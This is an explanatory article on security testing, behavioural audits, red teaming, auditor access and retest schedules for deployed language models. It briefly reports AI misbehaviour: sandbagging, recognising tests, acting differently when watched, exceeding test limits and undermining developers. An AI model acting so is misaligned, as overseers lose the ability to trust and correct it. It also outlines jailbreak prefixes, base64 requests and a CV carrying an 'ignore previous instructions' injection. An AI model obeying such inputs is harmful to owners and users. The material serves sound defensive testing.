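# Penetration testing and behavioural safety audits of deployed language models

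## What is tested after a language model is released

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word fragment. Companies release these models in products such as chatbots, search assistants, coding tools, and agents that send email or query a database for a user. Once a product is in use, people continue to test it in two ways. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break the system's security within an agreed scope, followed by a report of the weaknesses found. A behaviour audit is a structured check of what the model says or does against a stated safety standard, such as a rule against encouraging self-harm.

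Penetration tests and behavioural safety audits both examine the deployed system, which includes the model and its hidden instructions, filters, tools, data sources and account settings. Testing the model alone misses a good deal. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on several years of such work at Microsoft, reports that applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks, depending on the rest of the system.

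### The layers of a deployed system

A company might give its staff an assistant that answers questions about internal documents. When an employee types a question, the surrounding software puts the company's hidden instructions before it, finds and adds documents that seem relevant, and sends the whole text to the model. Filters check the model's input and output. If the output calls for a tool, such as a calendar or a database, the software runs it.

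The model can produce false or harmful text even when everything around it works. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and suspending accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a pupil might ask for an essay from a homework tutor that should never write one. The tutor refuses, but it writes the essay when the pupil asks again and tells it to begin with "Sure, here's". More capable models can be easier to jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a large model may follow a malicious request that a small model cannot read because it is written in base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits.

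The product's owner places hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. Users can often get the model to repeat them. The severity of such a leak depends on what the prompt contains. Patel (2026), who runs the security firm Redfox, rates a leaked prompt that only sets the tone as low risk and one that contains a database connection string as critical. Relying on the system prompt to enforce security is a more basic mistake. The OWASP AI Exchange, a community that publishes security advice, says in its guide *AI security testing* that a control that exists only in the system prompt gives no enforceable protection against an attacker who can insert their own instructions.

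A filter can reveal the information it is meant to protect. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), an account of a year of testing at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an assistant with a filter on any mention of a secret project. When asked about "project c" and then "project cass", the assistant replied that it found no references. When asked about "project cassiterite", it replied that it couldn't discuss that, which confirmed the project's name.

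Retrieval, the step that looks up documents, can show employees too much. Harang observes that people are very bad at setting file permissions, and retrieval systems search well enough to find files that nobody meant to share. Retrieval also exposes the assistant to prompt injection by outsiders, in which instructions hidden in content the model reads, or typed by a user, override those of the system's owner. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. Without any access to the recruiter's system, a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

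When a language model has access to tools, its bad output can lead to bad actions. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Patel warns that the model's reply can read like a refusal while the software still carries out the tool call, so testers have to check the calls as well as the text.

Testers also find flaws in the software around the model. Harang's team saw links in a model's answer that sent private session data to an outside server when clicked, and logs that kept copies of confidential text where unauthorised people could read it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a flaw unrelated to the model in a video application. It ran an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video library, so an attacker could potentially reach the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made video file.

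Account settings control who can see which data and sometimes how the model behaves. Patel checks whether one customer's key gives access to another customer's conversations. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when step-by-step reasoning was switched off, but with reasoning on they looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an audit of the default setting may not describe the product customers get.

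A common checklist for all this is the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, whose current edition OWASP (2026) published in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection stays in first place, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (roughly, tools with too much power). Several other entries match a layer, such as hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the index used for retrieval, and improper handling of output. Entries that don't match a layer include risks from suppliers and "unbounded consumption", where an attacker runs up the owner's bill.

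### Security failures and behaviour failures

A security failure gives someone data or control that the system's owner did not grant. A behaviour failure is an answer or action that violates a safety standard, whether or not anyone has broken in. Microsoft's team sorts its findings in much the same way, separating stolen data and credentials from hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material.

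A language model can behave harmfully when no one is attacking it, and a team that only plays the attacker will miss these cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues have testers play a user who has lost a relative or who speaks of self-harm, and look at how the chatbot responds. They consider it probably worse for an ordinary user to stumble on harmful content than for an attacker to extract the same content with effort.

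Practitioners disagree about whether jailbreaks are security issues. Harang's slides list them under "Still not a security issue", except on a very strained reading, while the OWASP AI Exchange includes jailbreak attempts in the attack set for a security test. Much of the disagreement is resolved once the tester considers what the model is connected to, so it is safer to classify a finding by its consequence than by the technique that produced it. A homework tutor that is jailbroken into writing an essay exposes nobody's data, but if the tutor could also issue refunds, a similar technique might cost its owner money.

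### Five ways of checking a system

Penetration tests and behaviour audits sit among three other activities that people easily confuse with them.

| Activity | Question | Who usually asks | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | What can this model do, and what are the risks of releasing it? | The developer, sometimes with a government institute | Scores and a risk assessment for the release decision |
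| Penetration test | Can an attacker make this product leak data or act against its owner? | The business that runs the product, or a customer who depends on it | A list of weaknesses, with steps to reproduce and repair them |
| Behaviour audit | How often does the system break a stated safety standard? | Developers, regulators, researchers | Rates for each kind of behaviour |
| Red teaming | What can go wrong that nobody has listed yet? | The developer's or operator's safety and security staff | Worked examples of failures |
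| Continuous monitoring | Is the system still working as intended with real users? | The operator | Alerts, incident records, trends |

Pre-release evaluation often measures capability, the most a model can do under favourable conditions, while a behavioural audit measures propensity, how likely the model is to act in a certain way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates the two in its guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) mainly covers capability tests and leaves propensity tests and attacks on safeguards to other documents.

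Red teaming is a method of finding security or behavioural failures by acting as an adversary, and a penetration test or an audit may use it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). One clear example of a failure is a useful result, even if nobody knows how often the failure occurs. In practice, people use these terms loosely. The OWASP AI Exchange includes simulated attacks on a model in "AI red teaming" and leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides, so the term "red team" in a contract is not enough to establish what the team will test.

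Monitoring means observing a system in use instead of staging trials. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, divides it into six kinds. An operator can track whether the system still works as intended, whether service is steady, whether people find the system clear and of good quality, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society at large. The main reason the report gives for monitoring after release is that controlled tests beforehand cannot reproduce all the ways people will use a product.

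### Rates, benchmarks and judge models

Nearly every report uses the term attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. If testers try the essay trick on 100 different assignments and get 20 essays, the rate is 20%. The rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because testers commonly count an assignment as a success if any one of many tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 responses per request to choose from,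 and the other had one.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models or versions. Kaplan's set on human oversight, a harmless example, has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified by its operator. Only unconditional acceptance scores as aligned. However, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, benchmarks measure notions of harm that somebody has already defined.

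People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so testers often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. In the tutor example, the judge model marks whether each reply contains a finished essay or only hints. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes automated red teaming as typically combining an attack model that writes the inputs, a target model that answers them, and a judge model.

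Automated judges make mistakes, and their error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more failures in the first and raises more false alarms on the second. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

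### What carries over from ordinary software testing

Much of conventional penetration testing still applies to deployed language models. Logins, access rights, rate limits and outdated components need the same checks as in any other product. But *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), the first article in a series by the security firm NVISO, describes a feeling many testers will recognise, that it still isn't clear what the tests have validated even when the suite passes and coverage looks good.

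Language models are hard to test partly because their output varies by chance. Conventional test suites rely on the same input giving the same output. A language model usually picks each word fragment at random from a weighted list, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, even if nothing has changed. A single clean run therefore proves very little. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to run each test several times and report how often an attack worked instead of just a pass or fail. When Bullwinkel and colleagues checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent it each prompt 50 times.

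Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the same weakness in older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command. Programmers can now prevent it by marking user input as data that is not to be executed. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. Harang gives the example of asking a model to translate into German a sentence that tells it to ignore the translation and give the square root of 144. The model may translate the sentence, answer 12, or do both.

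David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully close this gap, and notes that an attacker can rephrase an injection in endless ways. A clean test result therefore shows only that a particular set of attacks failed, and the gap may remain. This makes it worth also testing how much damage a successful injection can do, since the owner can limit what the tools do even when nobody can guarantee what the model will output.

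Judging whether an answer is harmful takes more interpretation than confirming that a password was stolen, because harm depends on the policy, the audience and sometimes the reader. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation if answered, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A high failure rate on such a set may reflect the prompts more than the model. Auditors therefore have to write down their standard before scoring anything, and should expect to defend it.

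Even careful testing on release day soon becomes outdated. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names, which is one source of drift, a change in a deployed system's behaviour over time, announced or not. Businesses also train models further for their own purposes, and earlier research that Kaplan cites found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. They connect new tools and document stores and rewrite the hidden instructions, and any of these changes can bring back a weakness that was fixed after an earlier test. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, excessive agency rose to third place on the 2026 list because applications are giving their models more tools. Attackers also keep developing new methods, so a product that passed its last test can fail the next one even if it hasn't changed. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers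 to repeat their tests regularly and to review their choice of attacks each time.

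## Who runs the tests and how much they are allowed to see

The choice of tester limits what these repeated tests can find. A developer's own engineers can read the logs, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. An academic with a paid account is free to criticise the company but sees only what the product returns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessment as it stood in December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

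### The testers

The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of tester, though individual contracts vary a good deal.

| Tester | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who decides on publication | Mainly before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Both, most heavily before |
| Developer's internal audit | Developer | Chief audit executive, with the board's approval | Board | Both |
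| Hired security firm | The product's owner | Owner and firm agree a scope | Owner | After the model's release, often before the product's launch |
| Business building on a model | The business | The business | The business | After the model's release |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute, by agreement with the developer | Institute, within that agreement | Mostly before |
| Legislative watchdog | Taxpayers | Lawmakers and the watchdog | Watchdog | After |
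| Non-profit evaluator | Donors, sometimes the developer | Evaluator, within the access it gets | Evaluator, often with the developer's approval | Both |
| Evaluation company | Usually the developer | Company and client | Depends on the contract | Both |
| Academic | Universities and grants | Academic | Academic | After |
| Bug-bounty hunter | The product's owner, per valid flaw | Owner sets the scope, hunter picks the attack | Owner's programme rules | After |

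A developer's own safety staff test a model earliest and see the most of it. They can try unfinished versions, change the filters and question the engineer who built them. Brundage and colleagues worry that a close-knit team may stop doubting itself, and that managers with a launch date to meet may press it to narrow its questions or sign off early.

Internal audit checks a company's controls from outside its product teams. In other industries, a dedicated department does this and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how it might work at frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced models. Auditors could examine the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and incident response) or the way the company decides on a release. Findings about the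 model go out of date fastest because new jailbreaks keep appearing, whereas committees and reporting lines change slowly. A company can staff the function itself, outsource it, or put outside specialists under its own chief audit executive. Outsourcing makes the auditors more independent but means sharing more sensitive information outside the company.

Hired security firms mostly test products. They attack the system, help the client repair it, and then test it again. Brundage and colleagues take this as evidence that testers can be adversarial and still cooperate with the client. The client usually keeps the report private.

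A business that builds on someone else's model controls its own hidden instructions, tools and document store, and can read its own logs, but it normally reaches the model only through the provider's interface. If the provider adjusts a filter, the business may notice only that the answers have changed. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

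Governments have set up testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and since 2025 it has focused on national security, including weaknesses in AI systems from rival countries. Institutes can get unusually deep access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK institute models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance when the two worked on preventing biological misuse of GPT-5. Institutes must also decide what to publish. Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method but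 would withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks, according to a post summarised by the UK institute.

Legislative watchdogs, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), answer to lawmakers and need no developer's approval to publish.

A few small organisations do much of the outside work on frontier models. METR measures how far AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cyberattacks. Most such groups are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Other non-profits examine products already on sale. Common Sense Media tests chatbots through ordinary accounts, and FAR.AI keeps a public leaderboard of safeguards.

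Academics choose their own questions but nearly always start testing after release. Bug-bounty hunters also start late, and they may attack only what the product's owner lists. The owner pays them for each valid flaw. Since hunters earn nothing for an attack that fails, a bounty programme produces reports of flaws but no estimate of how often the system withstands attack.

### A ladder of access

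The homework tutor that should never write a pupil's essay shows what a tester gains with each step up in access.

1. With an ordinary user account, the tester sees the tutor as pupils do and can establish that it sometimes writes the essay. When it refuses, the tester can't tell whether the model declined or a filter stepped in.

2. With the programming interface (API), the tester can send the same request thousands of times and measure a rate. The interface may lack the tutor's own hidden instructions and filters, in which case the rate describes a different system from the one pupils use.

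3. With the filters switched off, the tester can find out what the model would do if the safeguards failed. Some developers also provide a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to answer any request. Comparing results with and without safeguards shows how much protection they add. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company describes giving both versions to testers in biology and cybersecurity.

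4. With the model's written reasoning, the tester may discover that it recognised the test, or that it underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI notes that some such cases may be visible only in the reasoning.

5. With logs and internal documents, the tester can check whether real pupils are getting essays, whether the company already knew, and whether it published only its most flattering results. These records can also confirm that the version under test is the one on sale.

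6. With access to staff, the tester can learn how people made decisions in practice, including the exceptions that nobody wrote down.

The last step depends on employees feeling free to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

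Access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, is somewhat separate from these levels of access. It lets a tester inspect the model's internal workings or train it further to see how easily that removes its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues expect weight access to give the most accurate risk assessments, but a month of logs would probably be more useful to the tutor's owner.

People often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they draw the lines in different places. Hurel and colleagues count the model's raw reasoning as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues list reasoning and switchable filters alongside access that they call black-box. A contract should therefore name each item the tester will get, since "black-box" might mean just a chat window or much more.

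### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. The levels account for time and independence as well as access, and at each higher level the auditor takes less on trust. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could find | What they could still miss |
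|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, its reasoning, filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, past incidents, records of decisions, staff across the company | Negligence; selective reporting; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in whatever the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
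| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Wholly new tricks; hardware compromised before delivery |

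The requirements for auditors also rise with each assurance level. A single small team can do an AAL-1 audit after the usual disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires accredited organisations and a waiting period for people who move between auditor and developer. At AAL-3 no auditor may depend on one client for its income, and at AAL-4 governments would probably have to take part.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice and auditors can already do it. One of the few examples they cite is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. An audit at this level is much better than a company's word alone, but the auditor mostly relies on what the company says and examines a single system.

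That gap is serious at a company with many systems, because an auditor might correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions, or a version built for one customer, is much riskier. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers, which they suggest could mean any company that has, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun some of the company's own tests and compare its written rules with what staff did. Brundage and colleagues don't ask for a higher level yet because AAL-3 looked very difficult in January 2026 and AAL-4 infeasible, and because they think an audit's expense should match the risk.

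Some developers have since given outside testers more access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether anyone would notice if models tried. The access and length are closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but each group is examining a limited set of questions rather than auditing the whole company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

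An audit through ordinary user accounts doesn't reach AAL-1, however well the auditors run it, but it may still be the best evidence of how a model behaves for customers. The levels measure how far an outsider can trust conclusions about a developer's safety, not whether a particular chatbot gives a distressed teenager a bad answer.

### Testing with and without notice

A developer that knows about a test can help the testers by opening its logs, switching off its filters and correcting factual mistakes in the draft report. It can also repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. But Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant privileged access can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. In principle, a developer could also recognise the testers' accounts and treat them differently.

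Covert testing gives developers no chance to prepare. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the GAO tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without their developers' knowledge. But covert testers can't see why a system behaved as it did. Two of the platforms deleted parts of the investigators' chats, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO could not determine whether safeguards or errors were responsible. With the platforms' logs, it might have settled the question quickly. Covert testers also can't try the model without its filters, and a suspended account can end their work early.

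Testers can get some of the benefits of both open and secret testing by telling the developer about the test but keeping the questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. OpenAI says it has offered some evaluators an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data.

Breaking into a system without permission may be a crime, so someone with authority over the system has to approve a penetration test. That person can keep the test secret from the staff who watch for attacks, so that it also shows whether they notice.

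### Why developers limit access

Developers limit testers' access mainly on security grounds. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, which was shared with approved researchers in February 2023 and then appeared in full, including its weights, on a public file-sharing network. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since an intruder could use it to plant a hidden flaw. Even a tester who can only ask the model questions might collect enough answers to train a partial imitation.

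The tests themselves can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. The company said some such tests are deliberately run with lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors get only the minimum information they need, partly because a detailed description of a safeguard may help someone defeat it. An assessor who works for several developers might also reveal one developer's secrets to another. Some of the information is subject to privacy law or export controls, so a developer may not be free to share it.

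The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests also takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do it well. To estimate the worst case before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few others had the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, and it changed the training process after their comments.

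The Forum represents developers, and Google supported the RUSI study, so both have an interest in caution about access. But the LLaMA leak was a real case of the risk they describe. The security argument is strongest where a tester could copy or alter the model. It is weaker for records of decisions and interviews with staff, since showing an auditor the minutes of a release meeting, for example, doesn't put the weights at risk. Hurel and colleagues don't include either among the kinds of access they rate for risk.

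Proposals for secure access borrow heavily from other industries. Companies planning a merger often put sensitive files in a "clean room", a closed environment where a small team can study them without passing them to colleagues who might misuse them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use similar rooms or work on monitored computers at the developer's offices. Hurel and colleagues add login credentials that expire automatically, isolated copies of the model for risky experiments, and contracts that forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

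Special hardware could protect both sides by letting an evaluator run secret tests on a secret model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft on secure NVIDIA chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that so far it has worked only on small systems not used in production.

The two sets of proposals conflict over monitoring of the tests. Hurel and colleagues want session logs and reviews of testers' queries, to catch anyone stealing the model. Brundage and colleagues want to stop the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't train its model to pass them. An agreement has to specify who reads the logs, and a third party may be the safest choice.

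### Money, publication and permission

In late September 2026 the heads of six large US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a voluntary commitment to the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

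Money is the most obvious source of conflicts of interest. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. Brundage and colleagues think such a rule is necessary but insufficient, because an assessor may still want another contract or continued access. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

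Many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer own shares in one, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning direct shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want the field to move away from having companies choose and pay their own auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would make assessors less dependent on any one company, but the industry as a whole would still be paying them, so much would depend on who controlled the fund.

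Rights over publication can matter more than payment. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its definition of confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research results that come from the publicly released version. Under that wording, a tester who finds a flaw before release is freer to publish it after reproducing it on the public version.

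Apollo's terms for its 2026 assessment are looser in some ways. As quoted by thezvi, they allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Anyone judging an outside assessment should look for these terms first, because if the report doesn't disclose them, the reader can't tell whether a missing result means that the testers found nothing or that they couldn't publish what they found.

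Testers without a contract are freer to publish but may have no permission to test. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through such terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. It examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. By contrast, Stanford HAI notes, people who look for flaws in ordinary software have established rules for disclosure, voluntary promises from companies and legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

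The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a version in which companies would protect good-faith research even when it exposed them to criticism, and researchers would respect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-bounty programmes, introduced a standard safe-harbour text that companies can adopt for AI testing.

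A safe harbour that only promises not to sue researchers doesn't stop the company from suspending their accounts, so they should ask for protection against suspension too. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. A bug-bounty hunter who attacks a shop's chatbot with the shop's permission may still be breaking the model supplier's terms, and should check both companies' rules first.

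## When tests are repeated: schedules, triggers and legal duties

Most owners need to repeat tests both on a schedule and after certain events. They might schedule a penetration test every year or an automated run every week, and test again after an incident or the release of a new model version.

### Calendar tests and event tests

Scheduled tests can catch unannounced model updates, which would not prompt a test at a business that tests only after known changes. If an update is equally likely to arrive on any day and the test can detect it, a yearly test finds it after six months on average, a quarterly test after about six and a half weeks, and a weekly test after three or four days.

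Frequent tests have to be inexpensive, so they are mostly automated and use the same questions each time. They will miss an attack published last month. A yearly penetration test is much broader, but a few months later the product may have a different model and different hidden instructions from those described in the report.

Event tests are well timed but often cover only the part that changed. Suppose the homework tutor gains a tool for emailing teachers. A team that checks only whether the emails arrive would miss an old weakness to prompt injection, which did little harm before but now lets a pupil send messages in the tutor's name. Event tests also depend on somebody recognising the event. Ten small edits to the hidden instructions may each seem too minor to test but together change how the tutor answers.

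A test can also happen too soon after the event that prompted it. Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and found that long conversations about suicide rarely triggered alerts to parents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. Testers who respond to a launch should confirm that the change is active on their accounts, and repeat part of the test a few weeks later.

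### Why fine-tuning calls for a retest

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples from a particular field, such as marked schoolwork for the tutor. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that even harmless examples can weaken the model's refusals. Researchers found that a frontier model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions. Others later found the same in several families of open models, including with LoRA, a method that uses less computation because it trains only a small number of added weights.

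One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the structure in the model's weights, which training for a new task overwrites. Other researchers dispute this because they could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. If they are right, a business can't count on protecting refusals by steering its training away from one part of the model, but whichever view is correct, it has to measure refusals after training.

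Seth and colleagues built a software library for doing so. It runs seven benchmarks on the model and averages the shares of harmful requests refused:

mean refusal rate = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*₇) / 7

The drop in this mean after fine-tuning measures the damage, but the mean can hide a serious failure. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests on every benchmark, and fine-tuning cuts one of the seven to 60%, the mean falls by only five points. A single benchmark is also a poor guide. Seth and colleagues cite an audit of publicly released models in which results differed between benchmarks even within one model family. Because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly, the library separately reports how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

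The business that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to run these tests, because the provider's results describe the model before fine-tuning. It should repeat them after each further round of training. Seth and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behaviour that developers had suppressed by "unlearning", which is training meant to remove such behaviour.

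### A schedule for one assistant

Suppose a small company runs the homework tutor for 40 schools on a rented model. It fine-tunes the model every summer and edits the hidden instructions about once a month. The tutor can search course documents and email teachers. A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| When | What the company tests |
|---|---|
| Every week | 60 fixed requests, 10 tries each, on the live product; a judge model scores the replies and a person checks a sample |
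| Every quarter | Attacks published since the last session; staff also replace a third of the weekly requests |
| Every year | A penetration test of the whole product by an outside firm, including logins and access between schools |
| New model version | Everything in the weekly and quarterly tests, on the old and new versions side by side, before the switch |
| Changed hidden instructions | The weekly requests, plus attempts to extract the new instructions, before the edit goes live |
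| New tool or data source | Instructions hidden in the new source, and the worst that a hijacked tutor could do with the tool |
| Fine-tuning | Several refusal benchmarks and a set of harmless requests, compared with the model before training |
| Newly published attack | The attack itself, within a week, or the same day if it works on the same model |
| Incident | The same conversation again, then variations on it; the company adds the useful ones to the weekly run |

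The weekly run produces 600 replies, which a judge model can score overnight. The company should decide beforehand what result would make it act, allowing for chance variation, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad week. The intervals between tests are a matter of judgement and depend mainly on how fast the product changes and how much harm it can do. If the tutor could also issue refunds, for example, one penetration test a year would probably be too few.

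### What continuous monitoring adds

Monitoring follows real pupils rather than the imaginary ones behind the weekly requests. In NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues collected the difficulties that practitioners have with monitoring. They began with 23 papers and drafted categories, partly with three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 people, and widened their reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by subject.

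Each of the six resulting categories has its own difficulties, and scheduled tests help with some more than others.

| Category of monitoring | A difficulty in the NIST report | How a scheduled test could help |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does it still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare against are often late, costly or unavailable | Ask questions with known answers |
| Operational: is the service steady? | Logs lie scattered across many systems | Follow a test conversation through the logs |
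| Human factors: is it clear to people, and good? | Little is known about who uses a system and why | Watch a sample of real users try it |
| Security: does it withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when watched | Try attacks that no real user has tried yet |
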